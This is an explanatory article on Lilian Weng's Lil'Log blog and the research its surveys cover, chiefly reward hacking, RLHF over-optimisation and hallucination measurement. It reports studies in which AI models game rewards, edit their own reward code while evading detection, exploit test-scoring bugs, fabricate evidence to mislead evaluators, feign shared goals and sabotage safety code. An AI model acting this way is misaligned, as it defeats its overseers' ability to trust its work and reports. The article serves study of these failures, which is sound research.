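# Lil'Log: Lilian Weng's technical blog and its surveys on AI safety

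## The blog, its author and its readers since 2017

Lil'Log, started in 2017, is the personal technical blog of Lilian Weng, an AI researcher who spent much of her career at OpenAI. Most posts are literature surveys, each explaining the methods from papers on one machine learning topic in a single long article. On the front page, Weng calls the posts "learning notes" and jokes that the number of grammar mistakes shows how much ChatGPT was involved. The early posts cover how to build and train neural networks. Later posts also cover how these systems fail, with long surveys of reward hacking (earning high reward without doing the intended task), fabricated answers and attacks on safety training.

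A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It generates text by choosing a token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. This is how it produces whole answers, code and commands to other software.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system takes an action in some situation and receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm then makes actions that led to more reward more likely. The goal is to maximise the total reward expected over a whole run, so an action that reduces reward at first can still be worth learning if it leads to more reward later.

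Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) extends RL to goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer. People compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is close to $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. RL then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The language model therefore learns from human judgment only through the reward model's approximation, and errors in that approximation are a main subject of Weng's 2024 survey of reward hacking.

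### Weng's career and her choice of subjects

Weng started the blog when she was new to deep learning. In a 2022 OpenAI interview, *The power of continuous learning*, she recalled having read so many papers that she could no longer keep them in order. She also said that the best way to learn something is to be able to teach it correctly. The first post, *An Overview of Deep Learning for Curious People* (June 2017), grew out of a talk she gave at a meetup.

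Weng spent her first two and a half years at OpenAI on its robotics team, which taught a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The team trained the hand's controller by RL in simulation, with no real-world training data. To make the controller work on the physical hand, the team used domain randomization, which varies the simulated world at random so that the real one looks like one more variation. Her posts on RL date mostly from 2018 to 2020, and one of them, *Domain Randomization for Sim2Real Transfer* (May 2019), surveys this technique.

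At the start of 2021 Weng took charge of OpenAI's Applied AI Research team. She told OpenAI that she and her colleagues there built tests of how readily language models produce hateful, sexual or violent text, and a classifier that detects unwanted content and explains why it is unwanted. They also worked on the company's image generator DALL·E, which had drawn only women when a user asked for a nurse and only white people when asked for a professor. In March 2021 she published *Reducing Toxicity in Language Models*, the blog's first long post on a safety problem in language models. She later led Safety Systems, the OpenAI group responsible for safeguards on its models. In her October 2023 survey of adversarial attacks, she mentioned her team's efforts to make safe behaviour the default.

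Weng left OpenAI in November 2024 and published her reward hacking survey on the 28th of that month. She then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Why We Think*, about using extra computation while a model answers, came out on 1 May 2025. Her posts then became rarer, and the next one came 14 months later, on 4 July 2026. The longest gap between January 2023 and May 2025 had been about five months.

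The July 2026 post, *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, covers the software around a language model and that software's role in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the means of building or running itself or its successor. Weng left Thinking Machines Lab later that month. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, the news site The Information reported within days that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, and The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had confirmed her return. No later post was known as of early December 2026.

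Weng has written about subjects close to her jobs since the blog began. This helps readers because she has worked on many of the problems she surveys and can tell which details matter in practice. But she also regularly assesses methods in which her employers have an interest, and the site has no editor.

### How a post is made

Weng usually begins a post by choosing one question and excluding related ones. *Prompt Engineering* (March 2023), for example, covers only language models that generate text one token at a time, and leaves out image generation and multimodal models. She then briefly summarises papers under thematic headings.

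The clearest example of the method is *The Transformer Family* (April 2020), which Weng later rewrote. It surveys variants of the Transformer, the network design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 and that underlies most current language models. By early 2023, research on the subject had grown so much that the post needed updating. Weng rearranged its sections, added newer papers and published the result as *The Transformer Family Version 2.0* (2023). The new version contains everything in the old one and is about twice as long, with an estimated reading time of about 45 minutes instead of 25. The old post stayed online, with a dated note at the top directing readers to the new one.

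Version 2.0 opens with a table of symbols for the whole article. A text of $L$ tokens becomes a matrix $\mathbf{X}$ with $L$ rows, each a vector of $d$ numbers. Multiplying $\mathbf{X}$ by three learned weight matrices gives the queries $\mathbf{Q}$, the keys $\mathbf{K}$ and the values $\mathbf{V}$. From these comes the attention matrix:

$$\mathbf{A} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{K}^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

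The entry $a_{ij}$ measures how much token $i$ draws on token $j$. To compute it, the network multiplies token $i$'s query by token $j$'s key and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, so that scores do not grow with vector length. Softmax then turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying $\mathbf{A}$ by $\mathbf{V}$ gives every token a weighted mixture of information from the others.

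Once the symbols are defined, a reader can see what each variant changes. In Weng's table, $S_i$ is the set of positions to which token $i$ may attend. If that set contains the whole text, the matrix has $L^2$ entries, and doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation. Many of the more efficient designs shrink $S_i$ in different ways. $\mathbf{P}$ is the encoding of positions, which a Transformer needs because the formula above does not account for word order. The original papers often use different letters for the same things, so Weng has to translate them. This saves readers a lot of work, but each translation could introduce an error that was not in the original.

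Her figures mostly come from the papers she discusses, with a credit in the caption. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, reproduces many such diagrams alongside formulas and step-by-step accounts of algorithms, and lists 35 references. She also gives her own opinions. For example, she calls the evidence for one system provisional because the system was compared with weak alternatives. Like her other surveys, the post includes a ready-made citation, with an entry in BibTeX, a format that many researchers use to manage references.

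Many posts also include dated notes about later changes. *Generalized Language Models*, on early large pre-trained models, is dated January 2019, but Weng kept extending it until November 2021, adding GPT-2, GPT-3 and several other models. She added sections to *What are Diffusion Models?* (July 2021) as late as April 2024. Occasionally she removes material. In May 2021 she cut a section from her survey of self-supervised learning and pointed readers to a full post on the subject. These updates keep old surveys useful but complicate citation, because a citation of a 2019 post may rely on a paragraph that Weng wrote two years later.

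### The technical posts

The posts outside safety and agents form a fairly complete record of what machine learning researchers worked on between 2017 and 2024. Personal Learnings' *Lil'Log*, a reader's catalogue, lists 44 posts in all, with estimated reading times from 9 to 52 minutes.

Several early posts concern language. *Learning Word Embedding* (October 2017) covers methods for representing words as vectors, so that words with related meanings lie close together. *Attention? Attention!* (June 2018) explains the mechanism that led to the Transformer, and *Generalized Language Models* covers networks that learn from large amounts of raw text before being adapted to a task. In *How to Build an Open-Domain Question Answering System?* (October 2020), Weng compares systems that look up documents before answering with those that rely on what the network learned in training.

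Weng wrote a four-part series on computer vision, *Object Detection for Dummies*, in 2017 and 2018. She returned to images in *Generalized Visual Language Models* (June 2022). She explains there that older captioning systems first ran an object detector over the picture and then produced text from the result, whereas the newer work in her survey extends a pre-trained language model to take in visual signals directly.

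Posts on RL form one of the largest groups. *A (Long) Peek into Reinforcement Learning* (February 2018) introduces the basic concepts. *Policy Gradient Algorithms* (April 2018), the 52-minute post, covers methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, by raising the probability of actions in proportion to the reward that followed them. One of these methods is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI later used for RLHF. *Meta Reinforcement Learning* (June 2019) covers training a system on many tasks so that it can solve an unfamiliar one quickly.

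*Neural Architecture Search* (August 2020) surveys ways to automate the design of neural networks. Weng notes that people designed the most successful networks by hand but may not have found the best ones. A related post, *Evolution Strategies* (September 2019), covers optimisation when one can evaluate a candidate solution but cannot compute which direction would improve it. She links back to her work on evolutionary algorithms in her 2026 harness survey, where the candidates are programs, rather than network weights, and language models rewrite them.

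The blog has a post on each of the main types of generative models, which produce new data resembling their training data. *From GAN to WGAN* (August 2017) describes generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a critic compete and improve each other. Two posts from 2018 cover variational autoencoders and flow-based models. *What are Diffusion Models?* explains the method behind many image generators, in which noise is added to an image step by step until only noise remains, and a network is trained to reverse the steps. In *Diffusion Models for Video Generation* (April 2024), Weng treats an image as a video of one frame. Longer videos are harder to generate because the frames must be consistent with one another and because good video data, especially paired with text, is difficult to collect.

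Weng published a three-part series, *Learning with not Enough Data*, between December 2021 and April 2022. It addresses the common case in which a developer has plenty of raw data but few labelled examples. The first part covers learning from labelled and unlabelled examples together. The second covers active learning, in which a developer with a fixed labelling budget chooses the examples that will be most useful for training the model. The third covers artificial data, made by altering existing examples without changing their meaning or by using a pre-trained model to generate new ones.

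Weng occasionally writes about deep learning theory. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Dramatically Overfitted?* (March 2019), she asks why networks with enough parameters to memorise their training data still do well on new data. *Some Math behind Neural Tangent Kernel* (September 2022) works through a proof that, in the limit of infinite width, networks trained from different random starting points reach the same result.

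Weng's older theoretical post *Anatomize Deep Learning with Information Theory* (September 2017) shows how a careful survey can become dated. In it, she described Naftali Tishby's proposal that training has two phases, in which a network first fits its data and then compresses what it has stored by discarding irrelevant detail. The following year, Andrew Saxe and colleagues reported in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that the second phase depends on the type of artificial neuron. They found compression in networks whose neurons saturate, meaning their output levels off for large inputs, but generally not in networks with the non-saturating neurons that most practitioners use. A reader who knows only Weng's 2017 account could easily mistake what was then an open hypothesis for an established result.

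The remaining posts concern the engineering of large models. *How to Train Really Large Models on Many GPUs?* (September 2021) explains how to divide a network and its training data among many processors. Weng and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman turned it into a shorter article for the company's blog in 2022. *Large Transformer Model Inference Optimization* (January 2023) covers running models after training, when the main expense comes from the time and memory needed for each answer.

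### Readers and reliability

Weng told OpenAI that she had not expected the blog to become popular among machine learning researchers. Its popularity is visible in research citations and course reading lists. Citations, which her BibTeX entries make easy, show that other authors found a post worth pointing to, perhaps as a convenient summary, but not that anyone checked it against the papers it covers. A place on a reading list shows that a teacher thought students could learn from the post. This is better evidence of clarity than of correctness, although a teacher who knows the subject well would probably notice gross errors.

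Weng also credits volunteer readers with translating her meta-learning survey into Chinese and two others into Korean. Translating an article of that length takes close reading, so the translations are stronger evidence of serious use than links or page views.

Recommendations tend to follow within days of a new post. Latent Space's *Lilian Weng summarizes 35 papers on Harness Engineering for RSI* (2026), an issue of a newsletter for AI engineers, called the July survey widely referenced. Its writers described themselves as fans and read the post partly for hints about the plans of Thinking Machines Lab, which Weng left later that month. They also pointed to a summary by Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, that connected the survey with systems Sakana had helped create. This attention shows that the blog influences what practitioners discuss, but some of it is due to Weng's position, and some comes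 from people whose own work the survey publicizes.

In 2021 Weng gave an invited talk at "Beyond Static Papers: Rethinking How We Share Scientific Understanding in ML", a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. The invitation suggests that the organisers saw her as experienced in explaining research in forms other than the usual paper.

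Lil'Log has no peer review, in which independent specialists examine a text before publication, though colleagues do help informally. Weng thanks John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, for extensive feedback and direct edits on *Why We Think*, and Ian Kivlichan for suggestions on her post about human data. *From GAN to WGAN* is also available on arXiv, a server for preprints (papers released before or without peer review), but arXiv does not peer-review papers either. A survey's sources may also lack peer review. In the harness post, 21 of the 35 references point to preprints. A reader who wants to rely on a number from Lil'Log therefore has to check both whether Weng reported it correctly and whether the original experiment supports it.

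Other publications balance speed, polish and checking differently. Distill, an online journal that began in the same year as Lil'Log, peer-reviewed its articles and encouraged interactive diagrams. Chris Olah, one of its founders, had earlier used his personal site, colah's blog, to explain single ideas at leisure with his own drawings. Weng covers far more papers per article and mostly reuses their figures. Connectionism, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in September 2025, is more strictly a research blog because it publishes the lab's own experiments, such as Horace He's investigation of why a language model can give different answers to identical requests even with random sampling switched off.

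The closest reviewed counterpart to Lil'Log may be the blog track of ICLR, the conference that invited Weng in 2021. ICLR Blogposts (2026) has had yearly editions since 2022, with a submission process and a page on reviewing. An April 2026 post by Zairah Mustahsan surveys statistical tools for judging whether differences between AI test scores are real. Such review takes time and volunteers, and Distill's editors suspended their journal in 2021, citing burnout among the people who ran it. Weng can publish without anyone's approval, so her survey dated 4 July 2026 could include two papers from June.

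## Theory and controlled experiments on reward hacking

Weng (2024), in *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, defines reward hacking as exploiting flaws or ambiguities in a reward function to earn high reward without learning the intended behaviour. Often the goal or environment is misspecified, so the agent is rewarded for the wrong thing. In the boat race *Coast Runners*, an agent given extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track circled the same blocks instead of finishing the race. Weng also includes reward tampering, which some researchers treat as a separate problem. In tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, for example by editing the code that computes its score.

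Weng explains reward hacking with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RL, the measure is the proxy reward, which training maximises in place of the true reward, or what the designers want. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this goes wrong. Regressional failure occurs because selecting the highest scores also selects for measurement errors that inflate the score. Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes a system into unusual states where the measure and the goal are no longer correlated. Causal failure occurs when the two are correlated but raising the measure does not advance the goal. Adversarial failure occurs when other parties manipulate the measure for their own ends.

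### When a changed reward is safe

A reward that comes only at the end of a long task gives an agent little to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, can easily change which behaviour earns the most reward. Weng describes an agent that learned to ride a bicycle in tiny circles because it was rewarded for moving closer to a goal but not penalised for moving away.

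In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a rough estimate of how promising it is. When action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$, the extra reward is

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a run of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

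$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ vanishes if the run ends in a state with zero potential, or if it continues indefinitely with $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded potentials. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy, or rule for choosing actions, therefore loses the same amount from the same start, and the best policy stays the best. For the cyclist, with $\gamma = 1$, a full circle would earn nothing.

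Weng writes that the discounted extra rewards sum to 0, which is true only if the starting state has zero potential. The error does not affect her conclusion, and her next formula correctly subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of each state. The theorem guarantees only that the extra rewards preserve the best policy under the original reward. If that reward is a poor proxy, the policy will still be bad.

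Weng does not discuss a more general result about proxies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected total rewards under each function. In other words, a switch from one policy to the other can improve the proxy score while making the true result worse.

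Their example is a robot that earns one point of true reward for each room it cleans: attic, bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan, but hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise doing nothing earns 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

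Skalse and colleagues proved that, on the set of all policies, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Two sums with different weights can rank a few isolated policies the same way, but when policies can vary continuously in every direction, some small change raises one sum and lowers the other.

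They also proved that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem. The original version allows sets with as few as two policies. If the true reward ranks one of the two higher, a proxy can only give the same ranking, reverse it or rank them equally, so no useful proxy can differ from the true reward.

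*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls Skalse and colleagues' definition clearly too restrictive and argues that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, since training may never reach the policies on which the rewards disagree. For example, a robot that solved climate change instead of washing dishes would get a low dishwashing score, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find such a solution.

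### More capable agents and over-optimised reward models

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments: traffic control, COVID policy, blood glucose management and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on each proxy, scored them by the true reward and varied the size of the agents' networks by two to four orders of magnitude. As the networks grew, true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size as true reward fell.

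In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks slowed the highway traffic slightly to let cars merge. Larger ones stopped the merging cars altogether, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast. In the other tasks, proxy and true reward were positively correlated, so checking the correlation before training would have given a designer little warning.

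Weng summarises the experiments as showing that more capable agents tend to earn less true reward, which fits five of the nine cases. One exception is *Riverraid*, where larger networks did well on both the proxy and true rewards when the proxy rewarded surviving with little shooting. The count also depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the glucose task, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk, but this counted as a failure because the true reward was defined as the cost of treatment to a poorer patient.

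In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a developer optimises a language model too hard against the reward model in RLHF. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

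They used RL and also a simpler method, best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

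Here $\pi(y)$ is the optimised model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ is the original model's. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the new one favours answers that the old one rarely gave. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gold score under best-of-$n$ sampling closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the damage from over-optimisation. Take the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The score is then $d - 0.1d^2$, whose slope, $1 - 0.2d$, reaches zero at $d = 5$. True reward peaks there at 2.5. By $d = 10$ it is back to zero, no better than before optimisation, even though the proxy score has kept rising.

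For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which grows very slowly with $n$. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers per question, then confirmed its prediction at 60,000, where the divergence is about 10 and $d$ is about 3.2. Reaching the peak in the invented example would take about 200 billion answers per question. RL moves a model much further from its starting point, and the gold score under RL followed a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$.

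The simple regressional form of Goodhart's law cannot fully explain the decline in the gold score. In that form, the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Part of every gain in the proxy would be illusory, or half if the reward and noise had equal variances, but the true reward would still rise with the proxy.

Weng misreports one of the paper's findings. She writes that larger language models over-optimise less, but Gao and colleagues found that they benefited less from optimisation and over-optimised by about the same amount as smaller ones. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost equal for models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and their gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence.

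Later work has extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the truth. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed the amount of preference data, for which Gao's team had found no clear law. In their account, the achievable gain grows roughly as

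$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. To double the useful budget, a developer must roughly square the number of comparisons. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons very well, but the gold judge was again a neural network. Such experiments measure how well one model approximates another, and leave out mistakes that people themselves make.

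### Human raters and model judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train language models of about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten minutes per program.

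Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The table shows how often evaluators accepted the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
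| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong choices. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own quick tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed proxy was the cause. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read carefully in the three minutes allowed, so the results are weak evidence of how experts with ample time would perform.

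Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious doubt in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they concede that their tests are not comprehensive. Weng's summary, written two months after the original paper appeared, presents its findings without reservation. Those findings are now better read as a plausible hypothesis that still needs a clean replication.

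Earlier that year, in *Thinking about High-Quality Human Data*, Weng (2024) had also described how the quality of human ratings can suffer at every step of collection: designing the task, choosing and training raters, and combining their answers. She stresses attention to detail and careful execution. She also shows that combined answers can be accurate, citing a 1907 report in *Nature* on a crowd that guessed the weight of an ox with surprising accuracy and a study in which non-experts evaluated machine translation well.

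Averaging people's ratings cancels out errors that go in different directions, but it does not remove a bias that most raters share. Weng's reward hacking survey cites an example from an analysis of RLHF preference data, where the best predictor of which answer people preferred was whether it agreed with the user's beliefs. A reward model trained on these ratings rewards a language model for sycophancy, which means telling users what they already think.

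Developers increasingly replace human raters with model judges, which are cheaper but have their own biases. Weng reports experiments by Peiyi Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer it saw and ChatGPT the second, even when instructed to ignore the order. The closer two answers were in quality, the more often a judge reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped them. It helped to ask for written reasons before a score, average scores over both orders, and send the most inconsistent cases to people.

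Model judges may also be biased towards their own writing. Weng describes a summarisation study in which models tended to score their own summaries higher than other models did, but she notes that the models were already dated. These biases matter more when a judge's score is used as a training reward, because the trained model can learn to exploit them.

Reward hacking can occur without training. In one experiment in Weng's survey, a single model wrote and judged an essay, revising it in response to its own feedback. The judge's scores drifted away from human scores, and the gap was larger for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4. In another experiment, a model rewrote tweets to attract more engagement, and they became more toxic. This problem was worse with larger models, so the two experiments do not show a consistent effect of model size.

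### From sycophancy to tampering

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether an agent that learns to cheat in one setting will also cheat in others. They trained a version of Claude 2 on a sequence of increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. As Weng recounts, the model first earned reward for agreeing with a user's politics, and then for praising a user's poem. Next it could mark unfinished items on a checklist as done. In the final environment, which the researchers held back from training, it could edit a mock version of its own reward code.

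Training on the easier environments increased cheating in the later ones, and occasionally the model rewrote its reward function without having been trained to. It both rewrote the function and avoided detection in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. Even models trained directly on reward hacking overwrote their reward less than 1% of the time. Further training to behave honestly in the two sycophancy environments made tampering less likely.

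The experiment shows that such generalisation is possible, but not how often it occurs in normal training, because the researchers designed each environment to be exploitable. Wen and colleagues make this criticism, pointing out that the rewards guided the model towards known kinds of misbehaviour. Small simulations have a related limit. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a gap between proxy and true reward into a simple grid, so that the effect of a mitigation on that gap can be measured exactly. Such exact measurement is possible because the researchers know the flaw in advance. Developers of large models often do not know where the flaws are, and a mitigation that closes a known gap may do nothing about the others.

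### Later evidence and mitigations

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) within months of Weng's survey. It documents ordinary tests in which leading models from several developers exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the task's set-up instead of solving the task. When asked, the same models disavowed such strategies, so they were not cheating out of ignorance of what users wanted. According to a wiki page titled *Reward Hacking*, a secondary source, METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 1–2% of attempts overall and in every run of one task. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk on a task with an easy exploit.

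A smaller comparison, *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, also found the most cheating in o3, often despite instructions not to cheat. It covered only four scenarios and used another language model to judge the results, which is an imperfect method.

Weng complained that most research defined or demonstrated reward hacking and that practical mitigations remained scarce, especially for language models. The work she reviewed supports this. It includes ten ideas from a 2016 agenda, such as capping rewards and planting vulnerabilities as trip wires. In another proposal, decoupled approval, people give feedback on an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes, so the agent's action cannot corrupt its own feedback. She also covers detectors that Pan and colleagues built to flag policies that behaved unlike a trusted one. Each detector scored below 60% on at least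 one task, where chance is 50%.

Weng's review leaves out experiments from 2023 and 2024 with ensembles, which combine several reward models so that a language model cannot exploit one model's errors as easily. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among methods that can reduce over-optimisation. Weng hoped to write a separate post on mitigations, but neither of her two later posts is on that subject.

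The most direct answer to her complaint came from Anthropic in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by RL in coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' goals. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

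Standard RLHF on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in agent tasks. Three other measures worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The last, known as inoculation prompting, largely stopped the cheating from spreading to other misbehaviour, though the model still cheated. Anthropic said it had begun using the technique to train Claude.

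These environments were far more realistic than Denison's, although the researchers still taught the models how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work. By 2026, Weng's complaint in its original form no longer applied to language models. Developers had tested mitigations in real training environments, but the one Anthropic adopted limits the consequences of reward hacking without fixing the flawed reward.

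## Measurements of hallucination and tests of resistance to attack

Factual claims are easier to judge than reward hacking because an evaluator can look many of them up, whereas researchers studying reward hacking often have to construct a true reward to compare with the proxy. *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs* (Weng, 2024) surveys how researchers measure and reduce false claims by language models. Weng uses "hallucination" only for fabricated output, not for every mistake, and distinguishes two kinds. An in-context hallucination conflicts with material the model was given, as when a summary contains a figure that is not in the original. An extrinsic hallucination has no support in world knowledge, for which the training data stand in. Searching the training data for every answer is impractical, so researchers check claims against sources such as Wikipedia.

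The survey covers extrinsic hallucination. Weng writes that to avoid it, a model must be factual and must also admit when it does not know an answer. A model that meets only one of these demands can still be of little use, as when it avoids false statements by declining every question.

### Learning new facts in fine-tuning

Weng looks for causes of hallucination in both stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from web text that is partly outdated or wrong. In fine-tuning, a shorter stage that adapts the model to a task, developers may introduce facts that are new to the model. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such facts cause errors.

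The researchers asked the model each of a set of short Wikipedia-based questions repeatedly, varying the examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as Unknown if the model never answered correctly, and divided the rest into three Known groups by how reliably it answered. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of Unknown facts and tested it on questions left out of training.

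The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones. It did best on the test when it had learned most of the Known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. As it learned more of the Unknown ones, its errors rose roughly in proportion. Stopping training early prevented much of this increase, and so did replacing the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". The study covered only one model.

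Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it did not know. In the smallest model, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts, so those facts caused the decline, not fine-tuning itself.

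Such training seems to cause forgetting mainly through interference between facts that the model represents in similar ways. Kaplan and colleagues tested this using invented facts about things that had either realistic names or random identifiers. Facts with realistic names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts, while those with random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million facts. This counts against the common explanation that such training teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows, because any unknown facts should then do similar harm. It also counts against the idea that the model had run out of room to store facts.

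To reduce the interference, they used self-distillation, which adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term rewards correct prediction of the training text. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises KL divergence from a copy of the model frozen after one pass over the known facts. The decline shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. With more ordinary instruction data, it shrank from 7.4 points to 1.7. Kaplan and colleagues count as a hallucination any wrong answer to a question the model used to get right. Their results therefore concern forgetting and provide little evidence about questions the model could never answer.

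### Checking an answer fact by fact

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so an evaluator learns little from a single verdict on the whole answer. *FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) splits each answer into short statements that each contain one fact, then calculates the percentage that a reliable source supports. ChatGPT's biographies scored only 58%. Weng adds that errors were more common for obscure people and for facts mentioned later in a biography.

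SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the fixed source with web search. A language model writes a search query for each fact, searches again if necessary and checks whether the results support the fact. SAFE's verdicts matched those of human annotators 72% of the time, and it cost one-twentieth as much. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. Weng concludes that SAFE works better than human annotators, but the sample was small and the annotators were crowd workers, not specialists.

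FActScore measures only precision, so a model can score well by writing very little. Wei and colleagues therefore added a measure of recall. Let $S$ be the number of supported facts, $N$ the number of unsupported ones and $K$ the number of supported facts that the evaluator wants in a full answer. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

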